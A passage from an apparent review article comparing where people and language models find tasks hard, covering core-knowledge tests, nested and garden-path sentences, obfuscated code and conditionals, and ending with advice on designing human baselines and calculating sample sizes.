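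A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. All the versions in the study also allowed for guessing. Tan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how each child would have done on every question.

Children and models tended to find the same tasks hard, and the match was closer for larger and more accurate models. Two random halves of the sample of children still matched each other more closely than even the best models matched the children. Most of this gap came from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly. Within tasks, the correlations between question difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small.

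The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, and badly on rotation and on completing patterns of shapes. Completing a pattern requires inferring an abstract rule, which few people would call elementary, so these results do not fit a simple division in which models find elementary things hard and advanced things easy.

Tan and colleagues also looked at kinds of question within a task. In mathematics, children were relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at multiplication and fractions. "Relatively" means that each kind of question was measured against the same group's average for the whole task. Suppose children score 80% on addition and 40% on fractions, with an average of 60%, while a model scores 85% and 75%, with an average of 80%. The children are 20 points above their average on addition and 20 below it on fractions, while the model is only 5 above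 and 5 below. So the children are relatively better at addition and the model at fractions, although both find addition easier. The published contrast is an interaction of this type, and it doesn't establish that the order of difficulty is reversed. The strongest models may have no order to reverse, since GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the mathematics questions in the analysis correctly.

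Counting is a better candidate. On the mathematics questions, models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture, while children struggled with multiplication and fractions. However, Tan and colleagues did not yet have human estimates for every kind of question.

Tan and colleagues report opposite orders for mental rotation. Children found flat silhouettes easier to rotate than three-dimensional shapes, and models found the three-dimensional shapes easier. This would be a clear order reversal if the models could do the task, but every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Tan and colleagues tried many instructions on several smaller models, including three trained specifically for spatial reasoning, and none reliably beat chance after they accounted for preferences for one answer position. A model that can't rotate shapes might still choose the option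 that looks more like the original, which could work slightly better for one set of pictures than for the other. Until a model scores well above chance on at least one kind of shape, the result is weak evidence of which kind models find harder to rotate.

The study also compared the wrong answers that children and models chose. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models chose answers most like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers were more like those of abler children. To that extent, models progressed with size as children do with age. The study measured similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has a weakness when models are accurate. To calculate the divergence, the proportion of children who chose each option is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that proportion to the model's, and the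 results are added. If 70% of children choose the right answer and 30% a wrong one, a model that splits 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02. A model that is always right has a divergence of about 7.7, and most of that figure depends on the tiny number (10⁻¹²) that Tan and colleagues added to each proportion to avoid dividing by zero. Each model answered each question about ten times, so a single wrong answer can change the divergence greatly.

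### Getting simple questions right every time

All the models in CoreCognition are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest models rarely fail a simple question outright. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures how consistently they get such questions right. Its name is a play on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The new benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

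Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and had a perfect score on a lenient measure that allows several attempts. They averaged 85.8% on a strict measure, which requires correct answers across repeated attempts and all four variations. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) as the best, with 92.4%.

To see how the scores can differ so much, suppose a model answers each of the four questions about mugs four times and gets 15 of the 16 answers right. Its single-attempt score for the family is 94%. It passes on the generous measure because it has solved every question at least once, but it fails on the strict one because of one wrong answer.

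If a family takes 16 correct answers to pass, a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The best five models passed many more, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. The models can solve the questions in those families, but not reliably.

The strict measure counts 16 answers as one, so it would be demanding for people too. Somebody who made one random slip in every hundred answers would pass 85% of families, about the same as the best models. A human baseline is therefore needed to tell whether the scores show a weakness of models or an ordinary effect of this way of counting. Kelly and colleagues ask how model errors relate to human difficulty, but their headline results don't include a human score. To qualify for the exam, an original question had to seem easy for people to reviewers, and at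 least one of five models had to get it wrong. The section "Designing a human baseline that can detect a reversal" discusses the effect of selecting questions by model failure. The headline results therefore establish neither a lead reversal nor an order reversal.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved a miscount of objects. Some of this was to be expected because 58% of the exam's questions include images, but wrong answers must still have been about twice as common on those questions as on questions with text alone, or more if some of the remaining mistakes also occurred on questions with images. Letting models reason for longer helped much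 less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

### Is the human order relevant to models?

Abilities are called elementary because people learn them early, which may have no bearing on how much computation they take or on what a model learns first. Infants spend their first years looking at objects and handling them, before they can read. Language models get far more language than any child and, as Tan and colleagues point out, much less of every other kind of data. A learner trained this way might well pick up fractions before it could follow a ball under a cup. Li and colleagues consider the related objection that there may be more than one way to achieve intelligence, so a machine could reach a human level without going through human stages.

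They reply that core knowledge may consist of principles that any intelligent agent needs. Some non-human animals appear to have parts of it, which would be surprising if it were only a by-product of human upbringing. If the principles are general, a model that becomes intelligent in a different way should also acquire them, and a test of core knowledge would be useful however the model developed. They add that models still invent facts and cope badly with unfamiliar situations, which may suggest that something basic is missing.

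This reply depends on the claim that advanced abilities need the early ones, and the data from Li and colleagues give that claim mixed support. Models with higher scores on most of the 12 abilities also did better on most of 26 other benchmarks, as we would expect if the claim were true. But a model's scores on hidden objects, continuity and spatial position were only weakly related to its scores on most of the abilities from later stages. Supporters of core knowledge can answer that the models used shortcuts to score well on the advanced questions, and GPT-4o's explanation of the bridge is a good example of such a shortcut. Critics can answer that if a model can pass the advanced questions without the early abilities, those questions do not require them. To settle this, researchers would need altered versions of many more advanced questions, since 45 pairs spread over the whole benchmark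 are too few to test each ability separately.

A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that models have trouble reading exact positions and quantities from images. This would account for the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, the failures on mental rotation and on counting objects in pictures, and o1's low score on seeing a scene from another position. It would also explain why models do badly at completing patterns of shapes, which is not an early ability. By contrast, a model can often answer a question about tools once it has recognised the objects in the picture. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the shuffled cups in words and asking about pictures of machines whose behaviour depends on the exact position of each part. If the models' trouble is with images, they should do well on the cups and badly on the machines.

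## Memory limits in reading sentences and code

Researchers often suggest that memory explains why people and models differ on text-only tasks, where trouble with images cannot be the cause. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, whereas a model can go back to any earlier word in its input.

### Holding a nested sentence in mind

*Working memory* is the mental system that keeps information available for a short time while a person uses it. It has to store and process at the same time, for example when somebody adds up prices while remembering the total so far. Reading depends on it too, especially when one clause sits inside another. "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" is grammatical English, but it gives the reader a lot to keep track of:

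1. Three nouns arrive before any verb, so the reader has to remember the man, the teacher and the student without knowing what any of them did.
2. "Liked" goes with the most recent noun, so the student liked the teacher.
3. "Called" goes with the noun before it, so the teacher called the man.
4. "Sat" goes with the first noun, so the man sat.

A reader who has forgotten the teacher by the third step can't work out who called whom. "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat" describes the same events but is much easier to read, because each verb comes soon after its subject.

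A language model doesn't have to hold on to the nouns in this way. It uses a mechanism called *attention*, which gives every earlier token a weight and draws information from those with high weights. The word "teacher" is still available at the end of the sentence, although the model can make a mistake by giving too much weight to another noun.

A *garden-path sentence* causes a different problem, because readers have to discard a wrong first interpretation rather than remember several nouns. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers usually take the deer to be what the man hunted. Then they reach "ran", whose subject can only be the deer. The sentence leaves open what the man hunted, but many readers go on believing that he hunted the deer.

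### Seven kinds of hard sentence

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven hard sentence structures, four of them garden paths. Each hard sentence had a matched easy version and a question, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" Each structure had 24 to 45 sentence pairs, and ten people answered the question about each sentence.

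The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5 (August 2025) used a low reasoning setting, and Qwen3-14B (2025) answered without reasoning first.

| Structure | Hard version | People | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5 | GPT-5 on easy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: subject taken for object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Garden path: verb taken for noun | The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5% | 22% | 45% | 80% |
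| Several negations | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0% | 79% | 83% | 94% |
| Garden path: clause taken for object | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7% | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Double nesting | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3% | 79% | 98% | 95% |
| Two similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
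| Garden path: shortened relative clause | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7% | 34% | 65% | 98% |

People scored below the 50% chance level on the yes-or-no questions because the sentences misled them and because answers that took longer than five seconds counted as wrong.

Across all 31 models, human and model accuracy differed by an average of 17.3 percentage points on garden-path sentences and 33.0 points on double nesting, regardless of which was higher. One small Gemma model got only 4% of the double-nesting questions right, well below people. Among the stronger models, the gap was large because they beat people, by as much as 66 points for GPT-5.

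Qwen3-14B shows a lead reversal. People outscored it by 20 points on sentences like the one about the policeman, and it outscored them by 47 points on double nesting. GPT-5 outscored people on all seven structures, but it shows an order reversal. People scored lower on double nesting than on shortened relative clauses (32.3% against 41.7%), while GPT-5 scored much higher on double nesting (98% against 65%). We would expect this if nesting is hard for people mainly because of memory limits. However, the two structures were tested with different sentences and different kinds of question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

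Two types of garden-path sentence also reverse in difficulty. People found sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers" harder than sentences like "The policeman saw the lights were off", but 25 of the 31 models showed the opposite order. The questions may be partly responsible. The expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is no, but someone who sees that the lights are off has presumably looked at them. GPT-5 was probably making this inference, since it scored only 53% on the easy versions of the policeman sentences, which contain no garden path. With more reasoning, it scored 92% on the policeman sentences and 81% on the houses sentences, which matches the human order.

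Despite these exchanges, the orders for models and people can be very similar overall. Across the seven structures, the rank correlation with people was 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025), the highest of any model. For GPT-5 at low effort, it was about 0.68, calculated from the published scores.

### What the matched versions add

For most structures and models, performance was worse on the hard version, as it was for people. Amouyal and colleagues found exceptions among the weakest models, which did badly on both versions, and the strongest, which did well on both. GPT-5, one of the strongest, scored 98% on nested sentences and 95% on the easy versions. With 40 sentences, that difference is about one sentence, so it is poor evidence of a reversal.

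The results for the deer sentences are harder to explain away. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scored 49% on the garden-path version and 37% on the easy one, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", while people scored 13.3% and 19.1%. This looks like an order reversal, and o3 got most of the questions wrong, so the task wasn't too easy for it to show a difference. But the difference between the human scores narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

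That p-value comes from an earlier study by the same group, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which asked why such sentences are hard. Besides reordering the clauses, the researchers tried replacing the deer with a child, which a man is unlikely to hunt, and using verbs like "washed", which make sense without an object because a boy can wash himself. People answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about the tempting misreading. All three changes tended to help, and making the misreading implausible helped more than reordering the clauses.

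The models mostly ranked the six conditions as people did. The best, o1-preview (September 2024), averaged 78%. Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence into two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models they analysed got over 90% of the reordered sentences right and did worse on the garden-path sentences. The models could access the whole sentence at once, so limited storage is an unlikely cause of their errors. A tendency to connect a hunter with a nearby deer could mislead both people and models. The correct answer to whether the man hunted the deer is "not necessarily", which the scoring treated as "no".

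Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences strain working memory, which is larger in models, while garden paths require readers to discard a misreading, where models have no such advantage. They say this needs further experiments. A difference in how the sentences were presented complicates the explanation. People saw them one word at a time, for half a second each, and couldn't look back, while the models received the sentence and the question together. People scored 32.3% on nested sentences without being able to reread them, and might score much higher if the sentence stayed on the screen. A written record of past moves similarly helped people in the box-searching game.

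### Nesting beyond two levels

A model can fail to follow a sentence even when it has every word available. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with one to six nested clauses. Some were plausible, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", which has two nested clauses. Others had the same grammar but described implausible events, such as a train pedalling past an airplane.

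Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% correct with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. They also relied more on real-world plausibility as nesting increased. With six nested clauses, Claude answered 80.9% of the easiest questions correctly when the events were plausible and 43.0% when they were not. Extended reasoning raised these scores to 94.6% and 91.9%, so the model could recover most of the structure if it worked through the sentence in writing.

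People's accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% for one to four nested clauses, while the models' accuracy declined steadily. Each human figure comes from three volunteers who answered six questions about a single sentence, so the rise at four clauses may reflect an easier sentence.

### Doing sums while reading

If spare capacity explains why models read differently from people, using up some of that capacity should make them read more like people. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested this by making seven models do arithmetic while they read.

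The test sentences were either plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") or implausible ("The cocktail blended the bartender"), followed by two further clauses. Earlier research had found that people under a heavy mental load are more likely to read the implausible version as if the bartender had done the blending, because they rely on what is likely and pay less attention to grammar.

Each model answered questions about the sentences in three conditions:

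- **Single task:** it read the plain sentence.
- **Noisy single task:** it read the sentence with sums woven between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", but ignored the sums.
- **Dual task:** it read the same jumbled text and solved the sums.

The noisy condition is needed because the jumbled text could itself make reading harder. Emura and Sugawara therefore checked whether accuracy fell more from plausible to implausible sentences in the dual task than in the noisy condition. It generally did for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% in every condition. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did about as badly with implausible sentences when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, so the jumbled text was enough to explain the effect in these models.

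The three models that shifted made many of their errors on sentences whose main words alone suggest a plausible event. Without its small words, for instance, "The chef sent the friend to the gift" suggests a chef sending a friend a gift. GPT-4o often made the same mistake with passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail".

Emura and Sugawara also gave people the task, using one-digit sums. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy one and 6.4 in the dual task. Solving the sums widened the gap by 2.9 points beyond the effect of the jumbled text. The change was in the same direction as in the three models, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, and the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

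This kind of experiment adds something that a comparison of scores can't provide. People and models differ in countless ways, and any of them could produce a gap between their scores. Here, the same model reads the same sentence with the same sums in it, and only the instruction to solve them changes. If its reading changes, the extra task must be responsible. (The section "Testing whether a reversal comes from a different mechanism" discusses this type of test in general.)

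What the extra task uses up is less clear. The sentence remains in the model's input, so the model has not forgotten the words as a person might. Solving the sums could draw attention away from words like "by" and "to", or the changed instructions could have some other effect, since models are sensitive to prompt wording. The experiment also didn't include garden paths or nested sentences, so it does not directly test Amouyal and colleagues' explanation.

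### When thinking makes people worse

An early attempt to predict where people and models would differ also relied on memory. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks that earlier studies had found people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They compared models that answered directly with models that first wrote out their reasoning (*chain of thought*). They expected reasoning to hurt models only on tasks where the cause of the human problem also applied to models.

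Reasoning before answering hurt performance on three tasks. In the first, models judged whether a string of letters followed the same hidden pattern as 15 examples. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of these problems, o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. In the second, recognising faces, all six models tested did worse with reasoning, probably because faces are hard to describe in words. In the third, models learned labels for ten vehicles, where a rule that seemed to fit had exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list without reasoning and 12.5 with it.

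Reasoning did not generally hurt on the other three tasks. The one that concerns memory was choosing the best of four apartments. In the original 2004 study, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for one second each, and chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. The models were given more than six times as many statements but could consult all of them while reasoning. When one apartment was clearly the best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%.

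If deliberating and not deliberating count as the two conditions, this is an order reversal, and memory is a natural explanation for it. But Liu and colleagues changed the task considerably for the models and acknowledge that these changes could explain the different result. A better test would let people reread the statements while they deliberated. All the models are from 2024, and newer reasoning models may not have the same weaknesses.

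### Code with misleading names

People reading code can also lose track of how values change from line to line. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates what short Python and JavaScript functions would output for a given input. *Obfuscation* means rewriting code to make it harder to understand without changing what it does. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same 20 functions to seven models.

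Each function came in five versions. The researchers replaced variable names with meaningless ones, or with misleading ones from unrelated programs. A function that computes a number sequence might be called "smoothArea". In another version, they broke up the *control flow*, the order in which the steps run, so that the reader has to jump around the code to follow it. The last version combined broken-up control flow with meaningless names.

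| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Broken-up control flow | Broken-up flow and meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced people | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (January 2025) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B (July 2025) | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

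The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same code as people, with rank correlations from 0.30 to 0.47. The correlations for two coding models and one model trained to follow instructions were between 0.02 and 0.10, and none differed reliably from zero. Low accuracy alone does not explain this difference, because Phi-4 Mini, the reasoning model with the highest correlation, got only 3% to 6% of its answers right. The reasoning models' correlations are also stronger than they look, because there are only about six human answers for each version of a function, and the resulting noise in the human scores limits how high the correlations can be.

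Experienced programmers are the exception to this agreement, because they did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le and colleagues call them experts and suggest that they depend less on names and more on the structure of the code. Misleading names may even help them. A familiar name in ordinary code may lead a reader to guess what it does, but a name that plainly doesn't fit may prompt the reader to stop guessing and follow the values. The response times are consistent with this, since correct answers took longer than wrong ones with misleading names but less time in most other versions.

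No model reproduced the experts' improvement with misleading names. DeepSeek's model dropped by 12 points, while the experts gained 15, which is an order reversal. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the coding models, rose from 9.4% to 13.4%, but it did equally well with meaningless names and was wrong most of the time in every version.

The experts' improvement is uncertain. They answered 17 of 42 questions correctly with the original names and 15 of 27 with misleading ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The "experts" were also undergraduates, and the highest level of experience they could report was a year or more. Their success with misleading names came mainly from Python, where they got 11 of 16 answers right, compared with 4 of 11 in JavaScript. The whole group also did better with misleading names than with the original ones in Python (50.0% against 37.5%), but much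 worse in JavaScript (26.2% against 43.3%). These particular Python functions may therefore have contributed to the experts' improvement, along with any special skill.

Memory for the text is unlikely to explain the models' errors. Le and colleagues asked models to remember an unrelated piece of information while they worked, which made almost no difference. Strictly limiting how much the models could write sharply reduced the accuracy of the better reasoning models. In programs with broken-up control flow, accuracy also fell as the number of separate states rose. The models seem to have trouble working out what happens at each step, even with all the code available, and writing the steps down helps them. People had pencil and paper for the same purpose. All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

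### Two meanings of "if"

People and models can also read a sentence differently when memory plays little part. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 313 people and 25 models short texts in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The text stayed on the screen while people typed their answers.

The study compared two kinds of conditional sentence. In one text, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. Most people conclude that Paul didn't get the money, although logically he could have been paid for some other reason. In another text, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The pizza is presumably in the oven whether or not John is hungry. Philosophers call this second kind a *biscuit conditional*.

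People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for ordinary conditionals and 57% of the time for biscuit conditionals. The models also did better on ordinary conditionals, but scored lower than people on both kinds. On the averages alone, the profiles look parallel, because the difference between the two kinds, measured in log-odds, was about the same for people and models, with no significant interaction (p = 0.733).

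The results for individual models are evidence against that interpretation. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly followed strict logic. When the "if" part of a conditional was false, they drew no conclusion about the rest, so they failed to give the expected answer to either question. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "only if". This reading gives the expected answer about the lawn, but it also implies that there is no pizza when John isn't hungry, so Llama 3.3 scored 97.2% on ordinary conditionals and 16.7% on biscuit conditionals. Averaging the two groups together produces the same order as in humans, even though most of the models apply one fixed rule to both kinds of sentence.

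Unlike people, one model, Falcon 7-B, did better on biscuit conditionals (47.2%) than on ordinary conditionals (5.6%). It tended to answer yes to everything, and yes is the expected answer only for biscuit conditionals.

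## Designing a human baseline that can detect a reversal

Many of the reversals reported so far are uncertain because the human scores came from a handful of people, or from questions or answer formats that differed from those given to the models. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planning the human side of the experiment around the comparison they want to make.

### Why one human average is not enough

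Many benchmarks publish a single human score, which can't reveal either kind of reversal. Suppose a model scores 50% with maps and 75% with lists on the bus test, and the makers report only that people average 70%. That average could come from people scoring 80% with maps and 60% with lists, which would be an order reversal. It could also come from 60% with maps and 80% with lists, in which case people find maps harder, as the model does, and outscore it on both versions.

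In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a case where nearly equal averages hid large differences between people and a model. They used Physion, a set of 1,200 short simulated videos that stop before the outcome, and the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. Chance is 50%. About 100 people judged each video. The model was Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learns from video, and the researchers trained a small classifier to turn its output into predictions. The model scored 73.2% overall and people scored 74.2%, but their scores on the eight types of scene were much further apart.

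| Scene | People | V-JEPA 2 | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling and sliding | 87.7% | 75.9% | +11.8 |
| Collision | 80.3% | 83.8% | −3.5 |
| Containment | 76.0% | 80.8% | −4.8 |
| Towers | 75.5% | 80.3% | −4.8 |
| Drop | 74.0% | 69.7% | +4.3 |
| Dominoes | 68.7% | 58.2% | +10.5 |
| Cloth | 67.7% | 60.9% | +6.8 |
| Linking | 63.8% | 75.6% | −11.8 |

People lead on four types of scene and the model on the other four, which is a lead reversal. The table also contains order reversals. For example, people did slightly better on dominoes than on linking, while the model did 17 points worse on dominoes. But these are different kinds of scene, so the comparison can't isolate what makes one harder. Li, Zheng and colleagues also warn that some of the rolling and sliding videos are sensitive to how the computer draws them, so they don't treat the gap on those scenes as evidence about physical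 reasoning.

Showing each video to 100 people doesn't remove the error that comes from using too few videos. If people's accuracy varies from video to video with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference in mean accuracy between two sets of 150 videos has a standard error of 25 × √(2/150), or 2.9 points, however many people watch them. The human difference between dominoes and linking is 4.9 points, so it might not reappear with new videos.

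### What past baselines lack

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of large general-purpose models in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They drew recommendations for a good baseline from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation, turned them into a checklist, and applied it to each study. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

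McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, draw on this work in a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They list several failings that matter for reversals:

- Small samples often make the human score noisy. Researchers should calculate the sample they need beforehand.
- Reports compare models with "experts" or the "human average" without saying who the people were.
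- Designers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which makes their scores less comparable with the models'.
- Readers can't tell whether a difference is due to chance unless both sides come with comparable statistics and a measure of uncertainty.

A published human figure may not be an average. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 lists human performance as 100%, but according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this means that of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task, at least two solved it at least partly. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving any given task, at least two would succeed on 99.6% of tasks, so a group that averages 60% could be listed at nearly 100%.

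SimpleBench is an example of a human baseline with few answers per question. It tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions. The project's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, gives a human score of 83.7% from nine people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and every model takes it five times. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, adds that each person answered 25 random questions, which makes 225 human answers, or about one per question.

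If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%. A baseline this rough was good enough for comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), which scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, far below people. But in Tabbit's snapshot from 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, all within that range. The best models are nominally ahead of the human average, but nine people are too few to establish who leads. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, seem to have no published scores.

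The baseline is even weaker as a source of human profiles. If the 225 answers were split equally among three kinds of question, each kind would have 75. By the calculation explained below, two kinds would then have to differ by about 17 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Choosing the comparison in advance

Before collecting data, researchers should write down which two conditions they will compare and which one they expect each group to find harder. The eight scene types in Physion form 28 pairs, and 7 of those pairs have opposite orders of difficulty for people and V-JEPA 2. Picking the most striking pair after seeing the results will probably exaggerate the reversal, because luck helped make that pair stand out.

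Moore and colleagues registered seven hypotheses about MindGames before they ran it. They limited the hypotheses to o1-preview, partly to avoid testing many models and reporting only those that fitted. People's slightly higher score in HIDDEN went against one of the hypotheses, so researchers need to predict it in advance and test it in a new experiment.

McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers who report on dangerous capabilities to state what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they disclosed this to the public or a credible outside body before testing. For a reversal on the bus test, researchers might register the prediction that people will score at least 10 points higher with maps and the model at least 10 points higher with lists. A 3-point difference either way would then not count as a success.

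### Matching the test and describing the people

People and models should get the same questions, instructions, answer format and tools. If people take only part of the test, the researchers can recalculate the model's score on that part.

Small differences in the instructions can affect the results. The standard SimpleBench prompt tells a model that it is an expert at reasoning and always picks "the most realistic answer". This is a useful hint on a trick question because it suggests that the tempting calculation may be irrelevant. For a fair comparison, people need the same hint. Researchers also tend to try several prompts and keep one that works well for the model, so they should put similar effort into testing the instructions for people. Even identical wording can place different demands on the two groups, as the next section discusses.

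Researchers should report how many people took part, what they knew about the subject and how they were recruited. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to include the time limit, the time people actually spent, the tools they could use and any rewards for doing well. In their invented example of a good report, 15 experts have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI. They earn bonuses for high scores, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or more.

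The rule against AI help is especially important here. Suppose a third of the people who take the bus test online paste the questions into the model that scores 50% with maps and 75% with lists. The others score 80% with maps and 60% with lists. The human averages become 70% and 65%, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 5 and the study may miss a real reversal.

The choice of participants can change how the conditions rank in difficulty as well as the overall score. Bus drivers who read timetables every day may find lists as easy as maps, while tourists may find lists harder. A study that recruits both groups should report their profiles separately.

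### Avoiding scores near chance or 100%

If a group guesses in both conditions or gets almost everything right in both, a test can't show which condition is harder for that group. Researchers can find a suitable difficulty with a small trial run, using people and questions that they leave out of the main experiment.

A study that misses that level can need many more answers to detect a difference. Suppose version B is easier than version A by one unit of log-odds. If a group scores 50% on A, it will score 73% on B, and about 66 answers per condition will give the study a good chance of detecting the difference. If the group scores 95% on A, it will score only 98% on B, and the study will need about 540 answers per condition.

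When people and models differ greatly in ability, no single difficulty level may suit both. The bus test could include towns with 5, 10 and 20 bus lines, each shown as a map and as a list. People might give useful scores with 10 lines and a strong model with 20. If people keep doing better on one version and models on the other at every size where neither group scores near chance or 100%, the reversal doesn't depend on one choice of difficulty. The researchers should change the number of lines in both versions together, because making only the lists longer would add another difference between the versions.

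### Randomising the conditions

Participants should be randomly assigned to conditions, and all conditions should be run during the same period. Otherwise, a difference between conditions may be due to a difference between the people who took them. MindGames had to rerun one condition later, which is one of the weaknesses of its human comparison.

A person can take both versions of the bus test, but not for the same town, because they might remember the answer. One solution is to split the 100 towns at random into two sets of 50:

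1. Half the people see the first set as maps and the second as lists.
2. The other half see the first set as lists and the second as maps.
3. Within each half, chance decides whether a person starts with maps or lists.

Every town then appears equally often in each version, and practice and tiredness affect both versions about equally. A model can answer all 200 questions if each one starts a new conversation and the model keeps no memory of the others.

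This arrangement can fail if one condition teaches people how to do the other. In MindGames, people who play REVEALED first see a screen listing the target's likes and knowledge, so they have a good idea of what to ask in HIDDEN, when the screen is gone. Playing HIDDEN first doesn't help as much with REVEALED. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first condition each person played, or avoid it by giving each person just one condition.

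### How many answers a reversal needs

People won 29% of MindGames games in HIDDEN and 22% in REVEALED. The number of games needed to tell two such percentages apart is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each condition. The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and to 80% *power*, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.29 and p₂ = 0.22, the top of the fraction is 7.85 × 0.3775 = 2.96 and the bottom is 0.0049, so n is about 605.

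MindGames had about 200 games per condition, which gives only about 36% power to detect a real difference of 7 points. The difference would have to be 12 or 13 points for power to reach 80%. The non-significant human result (p = 0.071) is therefore weak evidence that people find the two conditions equally hard. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) similarly concludes that when people choose between the outputs of two models, inconclusive results often mean that the researchers collected too few judgments rather than that the models are equally good.

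Even 605 games per condition may be too few, because that figure is correct only if the true difference is the 7 points observed. If the true difference were 5 points (27% against 22%), the study would need about 1,160 games per condition. Large effects take much less data to detect. The difference between 80% and 60% in the bus test needs only about 80 answers per condition.

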